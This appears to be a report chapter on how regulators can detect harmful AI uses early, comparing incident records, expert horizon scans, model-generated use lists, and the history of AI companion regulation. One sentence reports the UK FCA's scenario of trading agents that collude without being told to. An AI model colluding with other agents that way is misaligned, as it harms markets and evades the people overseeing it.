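A harm record appears only after a use has spread far enough to hurt someone whose case gets noticed. If one in 64 harmful events reaches a database, the three cases needed for a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) signal represent about 190 events. If the total number of events doubles every three months, it reaches 190 about 23 months after the first event.

Recording the cases adds more time. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date a database listed for an incident with the date the harm began. Where they knew both, the listed date was a median of 117 days later, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 5 to 485 days. The database can add the entry even later than the listed date. Of the first 100 incidents that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, 40 happened before 2026, including a wrongful arrest in June 2021, so the database added them at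 least four months after the event.

Records of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, can reveal a dangerous AI use sooner than records of injuries. For example, a self-driving bus crashed into a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, in November 2026 without hurting anyone, and the AI Incident Database recorded the crash within days. If near misses are ten times as common as injuries and equally likely to be recorded, and both double every three months, the third near-miss record will appear about ten months before the third injury record.

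People have less reason to report a near miss than an incident that caused harm, and near misses are often hard to find in existing records. The OECD groups them with other hazards. On 1 December 2026, its hazards included AI-driven attacks on Greek ministries that defenders had stopped, and a forecast that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse. Only the attacks are near misses, so an analyst would have to separate real events from predictions. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will not help because it does not cover near misses.

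## Asking experts and generating possible uses in advance

Usage data, misuse reports and incident records reveal a use only after someone has started it. To identify uses earlier, a team can ask experts which ones are likely to appear, or have a language model generate possible uses and then judge which would be dangerous. The results are guesses, so the team has to make them specific enough to check later and choose which ones deserve its time.

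### The steps of a horizon scan

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019) treats it as only one part of foresight, the wider work of preparing decisions about the future.

Suppose a consumer authority wants to find harmful uses of AI agents that talk to people by phone. It first sets the scope, for example unlisted uses that could reach a million people in the EU by the end of 2028. It then asks about 20 participants to submit a few candidates each, with evidence such as a patent, a prototype or a sales brochure. EU institutions begin their joint scan similarly, by collecting what the European Commission's *ESPAS Horizon Scanning* calls "signs of new".

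Candidate uses have to be narrow enough to score. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, separate the domain (such as hiring) from the specific problem within it (such as analysing videos of job interviews) and from the context, which includes who sees the result. People can assess "AI agents that phone debtors and increase the pressure depending on their replies", but "AI in debt collection" is only a domain.

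Each participant then privately scores every candidate, say from 0 to 100, for how harmful it could become and how little attention it has received. People score less carefully as they tire, so organisers can give each person the list in a different order. The group discusses the 30 or so highest-scoring candidates, and someone other than the proposer checks the evidence for each. Participants then score again in private, and the top 10 or 15 become the short list.

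Private scoring stops a senior or forceful participant from setting everyone's answers, and it lets people change their minds without admitting it. It cannot make up for a badly chosen panel. Experts tend to overlook harms outside their own experience, so a panel looking for dangerous uses of AI in debt collection should include debt advisers and people who have been in debt.

### Combining expert estimates

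The rounds of private scoring come from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, developed during the Cold War. Participants answer a questionnaire alone. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and participants answer again. In the classic version, participants never meet. Answers usually move closer together, either because people have learned from one another or because those with unusual views have given in. The organiser should therefore keep the first-round answers and the reasons for them.

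The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for its four steps:

- Investigate: each expert researches the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
- Discuss: the group sees all the estimates without names and compares evidence and interpretations of the question.
- Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
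- Aggregate: the organiser combines the second answers mathematically, so the group does not have to agree.

Both methods need a question with a clear answer, such as "By 31 December 2028, will consumer authorities in at least three EU countries each have received 100 complaints about AI agents that phone debtors?" The question "Will AI debt collection become a problem?" has no clear answer. Suppose five experts give these final estimates, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not.

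| Expert | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.020 |
| B | 5% | 0.053 |
| C | 10% | 0.111 |
| D | 20% | 0.250 |
| E | 60% | 1.500 |

The median, or middle estimate, is 10 per cent. The ordinary average is 19.4 per cent, which expert E pulls upwards. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root:

combined odds = (0.020 × 0.053 × 0.111 × 0.250 × 1.500)^(1/5) ≈ 0.135

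probability = 0.135 ÷ (1 + 0.135) ≈ 11.9%

If E's estimate rose to 95 per cent, the median would stay at 10 per cent, while the geometric mean would give 18.3 per cent. The median protects the result from one careless answer, but it would also ignore how sure E is, and E may be the only panel member who has seen such a product demonstrated. The geometric mean would take E's confidence into account, but a single answer of zero would make the combined probability zero. Organisers should choose the method before they see the estimates. Under a rule to investigate anything above 11 per cent, they would investigate this case if they used the geometric mean but not if they used the median.

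### What public bodies publish

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises run by government units and international initiatives from 2020 to 2025, and on *Scan of scans*, in which the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI synthesised 64 openly available technology scans. The OECD report examines how governments scan, and it identifies technologies such as advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering. These are much broader than a use case, so a regulator could not attach a useful probability or trigger to any of them. The report also finds that early signals are hard to interpret and calls for robust standards.

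The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published its first technology scan, *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026*, in June 2026. It names fairly specific uses, including AI "proxies" that manage a customer's money, sales tactics meant to manipulate those proxies, and networks of agents that let one person run a large fraud. It also describes trading agents that collude without anyone telling them to. The FCA states that the scan is not a set of predictions or regulatory guidance, and the chapters on personal finance and financial crime give no probabilities or triggers for action for these uses.

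Some of the FCA's descriptions could easily become triggers for an assessment. The FCA expects people to hand over control to an AI proxy in stages. The proxy first explains products, then recommends actions, and finally moves money by itself and sends the customer occasional summaries. A regulator could ask banks each quarter what share of customers had reached the last stage, and begin an assessment when that share passed, say, 2 per cent.

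The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is much more general. It gives British officials five scenarios for 2030, built from six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves and how widely people adopt it. The office excluded likelihood estimates from the project's scope. It suggests that the scenarios can help provide early warnings, but none of its four stages for building them includes choosing an event that should prompt action. Policy teams have to work out for themselves what each scenario would mean in their area.

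These exercises ask everyone to score the same candidate uses, unlike the European Commission's stakeholder consultation for its first review of the EU lists, which collected opinions.

### Generating uses with a language model

A language model can generate thousands of candidate uses in an afternoon, whereas a panel of 20 people may produce 80 in a few weeks. Researchers have tested several ways of making model-generated candidates useful.

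In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for uses of facial recognition. They required each use to specify the domain, the purpose, the AI capability, the user and the person affected. Without further guidance a model tends to repeat well-known uses, so they also supplied 46 domains, starting with the eight area headings in Annex III. GPT-4 produced 138 uses and marked eight as unlikely. Most of the practitioners who rated the other 130 agreed that they were realistic, but classed 91 as already existing and only 39 as still to come.

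The list included 72 of the 75 uses the researchers had found in 97 academic articles, or 96 per cent. They matched the uses loosely, counting a general description and a specific one as the same use. Despite this high coverage, the list missed an important use: smart glasses that show the names and social media activity of people the wearer looks at. Two Harvard students demonstrated a system of this kind later that year.

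GPT-4 also sorted the uses under the EU AI Act, and its labels matched the majority view of three compliance experts in 94.5 per cent of cases. That figure probably overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the experts saw its label and reasoning before giving their own. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

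GPT-4 classified 62 of the 138 uses as limited or low risk, but a dangerous use that legislators have not listed would also correctly receive that label. To find gaps in the law, a detection team has to ask about harm separately and look for uses that score high on harm but are not on the lists.

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known use and generates possible harms. The system makes a grid of affected groups and types of AI error. Each cell becomes a short story, such as one in which a hiring system rejects a qualified applicant, and both crowdworkers and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, complete the story with a harm. Across five uses, this produced 4,113 proposed harms, of which only 7 per cent made no sense or were not harms. People and the model found partly different harms. For hiring, each found about 11 types of harm per affected group, and together they found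 13.6.

In *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), 295 people in the United States listed about 2,000 possible uses of current and future AI. About 46 per cent of their ideas for current AI concerned personal life and 5 per cent concerned work. Annex III mostly covers decisions made by organisations, so the public may be better than compliance experts at suggesting uses it omits. Participants then considered what would happen if their chosen use failed, if someone misused it, and if nobody developed it. They raised harms that complement expert lists, including loss of trust in institutions.

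Two other tools help people identify harms. *Farsight* (2024) shows people generated uses and harms while they build an AI application. Participants foresaw significantly more harms with it than with existing resources, and the quality was about the same. *ECHO* (2025) had participants read 40 generated stories about biased AI and choose harms from a fixed list. The fixed list makes answers easy to compare, but participants can't report a harm that isn't on it.

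Models can also do the scoring. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) compares several OpenAI models with human raters on scenarios of harm in the news media. It prompts the model to act as a panel of five judges, including a professor of communication at a European university. Because one model plays all five judges, they share its blind spots, so a team should not combine their scores as if they came from five independent experts.

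### Tests against real incidents

The most direct test of a method is to describe a real case as if it had not happened yet and see whether the method predicts the harm. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, rewrote 200 entries from the AI Incident Database as if the incidents had not yet happened. They also had ChatGPT write 120 pairs of a use and an unrelated risk, such as discrimination by a system that helps a car change lanes. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, whether each risk applied, and compared its answers with those of LITMUS, a system that searches the web for evidence for and against a risk.

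| System and wording of the claim | Real risks found (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 199 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 200 | 55 |
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 196 | 33 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 177 | 11 |

The plain model missed almost nothing because it tends to flag too many pairs as risky. Suppose a team checks 1,000 pairs of uses and risks, of which 10 are real. At the rates in the first row, the model would flag all 10 and about 264 false ones, so one flag in 27 would be right. At the rates in the last row, LITMUS would flag about nine real risks and 91 false ones, so one flag in 11 would be right. Tirupathi and colleagues describe LITMUS as far more consistent than the plain model, but its false alarms fell by two-thirds when the wording changed.

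LITMUS has a more serious problem with new uses. When it finds too little evidence to decide, it gives the same verdict as when the evidence contradicts the risk, so a use that nobody has studied would tend to look safe. The search can also find the wrong evidence. One case described a model for forecasting house prices. The case was based on the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying business after inaccurate predictions. LITMUS found research on highly accurate price models and rejected the risk.

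*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches new AI products with past incidents. The system compares descriptions of 10,443 products with 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC database and ranks the most relevant incidents for each product. It uses features such as the technology, setting and intended users, as well as similar wording. Judges preferred its choices to those of a generic baseline in 86.2 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 85.3 per cent for products from the 20 months after the training data ended, so the ranking did not go out of date quickly.

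A language model judged those comparisons, with people checking a sample, and GPT-4o had supplied the relevance scores used in training. The result shows that the system's output matches a language model's relevance ratings. To test foresight, researchers would have to follow the later products and count how many caused the kind of harm that RiskLens had ranked first.

### How accurate experts have been

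Few organisers go back and check an old scan, but conservation scientists led by William Sutherland reviewed their first global scan, from 2009, after ten years. Of its 15 topics, they judged that five, including microplastic pollution, had gone on to have widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. That is a good record for a short list, although some of the same people made the list and judged the outcome. The count also leaves out topics that became important by 2019 but were not among the 15.

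Expert panels have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, AI specialists and other experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute later asked biosecurity experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. They typically expected this in 2030 or later, but OpenAI's o3 model did it in 2025.

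These forecasts were about ability, but a harmful use also needs someone to build it and people to adopt it. A panel that is too cautious about ability could therefore still expect a particular use too soon. Practitioners in the ExploreGen study rated how likely each facial recognition use was to spread, and compliance experts were more confident than developers. Researchers could now check which group's ratings were more accurate.

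The FCA's scan allows a rougher check. It warned in June 2026 that AI could hold long, intimate conversations with fraud victims on an industrial scale. Anthropic had already observed a related scheme on dating apps in April, but did not publish the case until September. The FCA also imagined autonomous AI probing banks' networks. By November, Google had described an attack that hackers' tools completed on their own. The FCA had identified the right kinds of harm, but one of them had already occurred by the time it published.

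Comparing an expert list with incidents can also make the list look better than it is. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* tests a ranking of security weaknesses in language models against a large set of AI incidents. More than a third of the incidents (2,394) fell outside the ranking's scope, including discriminatory hiring tools and facial recognition errors. The researchers attribute this to how they gathered the incidents. That explanation is reasonable for a list about security, but a team looking for harmful uses of every kind should count such cases as misses.

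Panels that give probabilities are easier to hold to account because their forecasts can be scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 11.9 per cent scores 0.78 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. An authority can learn almost nothing about a panel's skill from one question, but if it asked 30 a year, it could soon compare the panel with a simple rule, such as assuming that no new use will spread.

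### From a long list to a decision

The main objection to this work is that it produces long lists that nobody acts on. Tools that generate harms make the problem worse. Reading the 4,113 harms from AHA! at one a minute would take almost 69 hours, and the professionals whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed warned that the tool replaces coming up with ideas with the demanding job of reviewing them. Knowing about a harm also does not ensure a response. EU officials knew about sexual deepfakes for years before they banned nudification apps, and another list that included the apps would probably have changed little.

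One remedy is to cut the list. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties, giving 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Voting has a drawback when the aim is early detection, because people tend to support what they recognise. The McGuinness Institute (2026), a New Zealand think tank, reports one foresight specialist's criticism that conventional scanning often responds only once signals have become more visible. A team could reserve two or three places on its short list for candidates that a few participants scored very high and the rest scored low.

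Another remedy is to work out what each candidate could lead to. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* follows scanning with futures wheels and cross-impact analysis. Futures wheels map the direct consequences of a change and then the consequences of those, while cross-impact analysis assesses how one development would make others more or less likely. This gives officials a clearer reason to care about a candidate, but it takes more of their time.

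A short list is more likely to lead to action if every entry has an owner and a trigger agreed in advance. For the debt collection example, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named official at the consumer authority |
| Measurements | Complaints that describe an AI debt call; number of large agencies using such agents |
| Trigger | 30 complaints in a quarter, or three large agencies |
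| Response | Ask AI providers for usage figures within two weeks and begin an assessment |
| Expiry | Drop or renew the entry after 12 months |

The expiry date keeps the list short, and the trigger saves officials from having to argue, once a signal arrives, about whether it is strong enough. There is little direct evidence that such arrangements work for AI. The tests of ExploreGen, AHA!, Farsight and RiskLens measured how people thought about risks or what they thought of the tool, and none tracked whether a finding led to a change in the rules.

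A short list of possible uses can make the other detection methods faster, even if it doesn't lead to a new rule. A provider that filters its conversations before clustering them has to guess what to filter for, and it can take those guesses from a scan. An analyst can also search incident records for a suspected use before the database has a label for it.

A forecast has less value as legal evidence. A panel's estimate could help show how widely people are likely to use a system, which is one of the Article 7 criteria. But the Commission also wants the risk to be demonstrable, and a probability from five experts is unlikely to be enough without complaints, usage figures or documented cases.

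## Which signals come first: the case of AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, romantic partner or source of emotional support. Some companions are dedicated apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, but some people also use general chatbots like ChatGPT this way. Usage data, complaints, expert warnings and lawsuits about companions all have dates, so we can see which kind of signal came first and which led to action.

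| Date | Signal | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 onwards | Replika users complain of sexual harassment in app reviews | |
| January 2018 | Developers of the XiaoIce chatbot report a session of over 29 hours | |
| December 2018 | XiaoIce's developers warn of addiction and isolation | |
| December 2021 | Researchers warn about people asking chatbots for psychotherapy | |
| January 2023 | Press reports on the Replika complaints | |
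| 2 February 2023 | | Italy restricts Replika's use of personal data |
| March 2023 | First widely reported death linked to a companion chatbot | |
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI over her son's suicide | |
| April 2025 | | Italy fines Replika's developer €5 million |
| June 2025 | Anthropic publishes figures on emotional use of Claude | |
| September 2025 | | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands data from seven companies |
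| November 2025 | | New York's first companion law takes effect |
| January 2026 | | California's first companion law takes effect |
| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy | Eight states sue OpenAI; New York passes a second law |
| November 2026 | A survey finds that a third of young people have an AI companion | |

### Early warnings and usage data

General warnings came long before AI companion products. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it and wrote about the danger in a 1976 book. But a regulator could not have used his warning to decide which product to examine or when.

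Microsoft had more specific evidence from XiaoIce, a companion it launched in China in 2014. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) describes a single session that lasted more than 29 hours. Later that year, Zhou, Li and colleagues reported in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that XiaoIce had communicated with over 660 million users, in sessions averaging 23 conversational turns. They designed the system to maximise that average over the long term. They also warned that users might become addicted or isolate themselves, and described making people take a break if they had talked long enough to risk harming their health.

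Microsoft could use the same XiaoIce logs to measure both commercial success and risk. Outsiders could see the average session length, but only Microsoft could count the users with extremely long sessions or check whether they kept coming back. A California law passed in 2025 requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. XiaoIce's developers had described a similar safeguard seven years earlier.

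Early independent research looked for benefits. In *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,854 public reviews of Replika and detailed answers from 66 users to learn what kinds of social support people received. Another team later searched Replika's reviews for harassment and found hundreds of complaints, so what a usage study detects depends heavily on what the researchers look for.

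In December 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* warned that people might trust human-like chatbots too much, and gave requests for psychotherapy as an example. It identified a use and a way that use could cause harm 14 months before any regulator acted, but it did not identify a product or estimate how many people were at risk.

Providers of general chatbots began publishing figures on emotional use only in 2025. In June of that year, Anthropic used Clio and found that emotional use accounted for 2.9 per cent of Claude conversations, with companionship and role-play together making up less than 0.5 per cent. Even a use that made up 0.05 per cent of conversations would reach a 50-conversation minimum in a sample of 100,000. Clustering could have revealed companion use early if companies had run it and published the results.

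Misuse reports gave no early warning about AI companions, because offering or using one does not in itself break a provider's rules. The closest case is the dating app fraud, which Anthropic did not report publicly until September 2026.

### How complaints led to Italy's order

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika posted from September 2017 to October 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, they kept 35,105 with negative wording. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Two people then read the flagged reviews and rejected 240, or 23 per cent, as false alarms. The researchers did not check most of the reviews that the model did not flag, so the number of missed complaints is unknown.

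The remaining 800 complaints go back to the app's first year. They became more common around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and peaked that December at 2.97 per cent of the month's reviews. A team that ranked complaints by volume could easily have ignored such a small share, but tracking this complaint monthly could have revealed the rise four or five months before Italy acted. It would also have turned up 21 reviewers who said they were minors.

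In January 2023, Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023) reported that Replika users had been complaining about unwanted sexual advances for almost two years. Three weeks later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the app's developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites tests by journalists that found risks to children, and app store complaints about sexual content. The Garante's own check found that Replika asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and did not block people who said they were underage.

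That last finding was especially useful because it showed a breach of an existing law. Luka needed a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation for handling children's data, so the Garante did not have to prove that companions cause emotional dependence. *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (Pollina and Coulter, 2023) quotes a children's privacy campaigner who wanted tools that influence a child's mood to count as health products. This approach would have addressed the emotional risk more directly, but it would have required a decision about how to classify the app.

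Luka responded by restricting erotic role-play, and Namvarpour and colleagues found that harassment complaints then fell significantly. Bad publicity may also have influenced the company. The fine came 26 months after the order. The European Data Protection Board's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”* confirms that the Garante opened the case on its own initiative after press reports, and adds that Replika's newer age checks still had flaws.

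### Deaths, lawsuits and laws in the United States

In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had used Character.AI, died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. More families then sued, and CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes a wave of claims that the app contributed to teenagers' mental health problems and deaths. A lawsuit identifies a product and a victim and can force a company to hand over internal records, but its allegations do not establish that a chatbot caused a death.

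DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) reports that FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called for a study of companions and children's mental health before the agency opened its inquiry. On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they tested for harm before and after launch, how they made money from engagement and how they enforced age limits. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so it did not have to suspect any of the companies of breaking the law.

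New York's first companion law took effect that November, and California's, which Garcia had campaigned for, took effect in January 2026. The number of proposals then rose quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states in 2026. By September, 12 states had passed companion laws, nine of which take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Most of the laws cover only chatbots with human-like features, but definitions and duties differ between states.

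California and New York, the two leading states, soon went further. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that California now requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits. New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen kinds of unsafe companion feature for under-18s from 1 January 2027. These include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law also requires providers to check users' ages and then delete the age data. Eight states had sued OpenAI earlier in October under general consumer protection laws.

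Character.AI's developer filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators, so regulation was not the only cause. Two days later, a group of state attorneys general filed a notice telling the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. They also accused the company of marketing the app as harmless despite knowing that it posed serious risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI announced in December that a bidder had won the platform at auction and that the service would keep running.

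Large surveys of AI companion use came late. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (Elon University, 2026) found that 27 per cent of US adults who use the internet made significant emotional or social use of AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that, in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33 per cent had an AI companion and about 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had a companion, nearly four-fifths of companion users would still have a strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion.

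Surveys can show how many people use a product, but they are less reliable for identifying who is at risk. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study of 1,000 users in which questionnaire scores indicated light to moderate dependence in 76 per cent. A regulator could not use a measure this broad to identify which users need protection.

### Comparing the four methods

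Expert warnings came first, followed by complaints and then Microsoft's usage data. The complaints about Replika were the first signal specific enough to act on, because they identified a product, a behaviour and a group of victims. In Italy, press coverage persuaded the data protection authority, the Garante, to act. In the United States, the order of events suggests that deaths and lawsuits mattered most, although the FTC did not say what prompted its inquiry.

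The table measures lead time up to Italy's order in February 2023, the first official action in this record.

| Method | Lead time | Coverage | False alarms | Cost | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | 5 years | One company's users, but not their lives offline | Likely, since long chats may be harmless | Low for the provider | Provider |
| Misuse reports | None | Selected rule-breakers | Probably few, since staff review cases | High, as investigators study each case | Provider |
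| Incident records and complaints | About 2 years for sustained complaints; none for deaths | Harms that someone noticed and reported | 23% of machine-flagged Replika reviews | Low to moderate | App stores, agencies, public databases |
| Expert judgement | 14 months for the 2021 warning; decades for general ones | Any use, including future ones | Probably many, but nobody has counted | Weeks of experts' time | Anyone who asks |

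We cannot rank these methods in general from one case. Companions are consumer products with public reviews, and some of their alleged victims were children whose families spoke to journalists. A tool that secretly scores tenants would produce neither kind of evidence. Misuse reports would be much better at detecting a new kind of fraud than they were at detecting harm from companions. Companions also make a good example only in hindsight. Experts may have issued equally confident warnings about uses that never caused serious harm, and a fair comparison would have to count those too.

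### Combining two signals

A team that has several weak signals can combine them with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. The calculation uses odds instead of probabilities:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often a signal appears for seriously harmful uses with how often it appears for other uses. All the figures below are invented. Suppose 5 per cent of the uses a team flags turn out to be seriously harmful, so the starting odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1 to 19. A newspaper then reports that a companion app is harassing its users. If such stories appear for 60 per cent of harmful uses and 10 per cent of others, the likelihood ratio is 6:

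odds = 1/19 × 6 ≈ 0.316

probability = 0.316 ÷ 1.316 ≈ 24%

Next, the team finds a sharp rise in app-store complaints. If this happens for 40 per cent of harmful uses and 10 per cent of others, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds rise to about 1.26, and the probability to 56 per cent.

This is correct only if the two signals are independent once we know whether the use is harmful. Suppose many of the complaints came from people who had read the newspaper story. The team should then estimate how often complaints rise after such a story. If they rise for 75 per cent of harmful uses and 60 per cent of others, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25, and the probability that the use is harmful reaches 28 per cent. If the team treated the complaints as independent, it would count much of the same evidence twice and almost double its estimate.

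The mistake can also happen in reverse, when journalists base a story on complaints. Vice quoted app-store reviews of Replika, and the Garante later cited both press reports and app-store reviews, which may have overlapped. The Garante's own test of the sign-up process was new evidence, because its result did not depend on what anyone had written about the app.

A missing signal is also evidence. If the team searched for news stories and found none, the likelihood ratio would be 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 0.44, and the probability would fall from 5 to about 2 per cent. This applies only if the team searched properly, in the languages the app's users speak.

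### Matching the response to the probability

The probability at which a team should act depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the use is seriously harmful, *F* the cost of acting if it is harmless, and *M* the harm that acting would prevent if it is harmful. Acting is worthwhile when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. How bad each error is depends on the response, so each response needs its own threshold. The figures in this example are again invented, on a scale where the harm from doing nothing about a harmful use is 100.

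| Response | Cost if harmless | Harm prevented if harmful | Best choice when *p* is | Example from AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | 0 | Below 10% | The European Commission's decision to monitor companions without listing them |
| Request data | 1 | 9 | 10–25% | The FTC's orders to seven companies |
| Warn | 6 | 24 | 25–50% | The attorneys general's notice about Character.AI |
| Restrict temporarily | 36 | 54 | Above 50% | The Garante's order against Replika |

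Each threshold is the point above which a response is better than the next mildest one. A restriction is 30 worse than a warning if the use is harmless and prevents 30 more harm if it is not, so the threshold is 30 ÷ (30 + 30), or 50 per cent. A restriction is better than doing nothing above 40 per cent, but a warning is better still between 40 and 50 per cent.

In the earlier example, the newspaper story alone would justify a request for data. The complaints, counted correctly, would justify a warning, but the team would restrict the app if it mistakenly treated them as independent. Requesting data first also helps because the provider's records can supply evidence that does not come from the news.

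Restricting a harmless companion can hurt the people who rely on it. Students in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* reported that Replika reduced their anxiety and gave them support similar to therapy. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, found reports of grief and helplessness among users whose companions had changed or disappeared. Some of this harm would occur even if the restriction were justified, but the simple formula doesn't count it. A regulator could reduce the harm by requiring notice to users or restricting only the dangerous feature.

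The threshold for action falls if the harm is harder to reverse or the restriction is easier to undo. Growth alone does not automatically lower it, because doubling the number of users may double both the harm from a miss and the harm from a mistaken restriction. If a short time limit cut the harm from a mistaken restriction from 30 to 10 and the harm prevented by a justified one from 30 to 20, the threshold would drop from 50 to 33 per cent. Italy's urgent procedure has a safeguard of this type. The Garante's president can act alone, but the order lapses unless the full authority ratifies it within 30 days.

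## How the EU reviewed its lists for the first time

The European Commission published its first yearly review of Article 5 and Annex III on 20 May 2026. It found one possible gap in the prohibitions, proposed no change to the high-risk list, and marked about ten other uses for monitoring. The EU uses this review to check whether its lists have fallen behind, so the review's evidence and timing are a good test of how well a list can keep up with new uses.

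### Three sources of evidence

The Commission first consulted the member states through subgroups of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. At meetings between 13 May and 5 June 2025, most governments present saw no need to change Article 5, and many took the same view of Annex III. Nine confirmed their position on Article 5 in writing, and seven did so for Annex III. They explained that they had little experience to judge from. The prohibitions had applied for three or four months, nobody could enforce them yet, and the high-risk duties did not yet apply.

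A few governments suggested additions. One proposed considering a ban on AI systems for developing or spreading malware. Others raised therapy chatbots that are not covered by medical device law, AI for personalised learning, and systems that help authorities decide who gets a driving licence or a permit for firearms or explosives.

The second source was a public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025. It mainly concerned how to put the high-risk rules into practice, but included several questions about the lists. Of the 547 responses, 409 came from organisations, including 150 companies, 56 civil society groups and five consumer organisations. Just over 10 per cent of respondents, or about 60, proposed new prohibitions. Around 20 per cent, or about 110, proposed changes to Annex III.

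The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, so a company that wrote in only to complain about paperwork would count as a supporter of the current Annex III. The apparent majority in favour of leaving the lists alone is therefore not useful evidence, though the suggestions are.

For its third source, the Commission analysed all 3,791 incidents that the OECD's news-based monitor recorded from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. It also consulted a catalogue of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), mainly to design the analysis.

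### How the Commission sorted the incidents

The Commission first sorted the incidents into six categories, according to which part of the Act, if any, was likely to deal with them. It gave only approximate shares because the monitor's short summaries often lacked the detail needed to classify incidents precisely. The counts below are those shares multiplied by the total, and could be wrong by a hundred or more.

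| Result of the first sorting | Commission's estimate | Rough count |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or covered by other EU laws | Almost half | 1,850 |
| Probably covered by the rules for AI in regulated products | About 10% | 380 |
| Probably covered by disclosure rules, or purely hypothetical | No figure given | 420 |
| Examined more closely | Around 30% | 1,140 |
| – of these, relevant to Article 5 | About two-thirds | 760 |
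| – of these, relevant to an Annex III area | About one-third | 380 |

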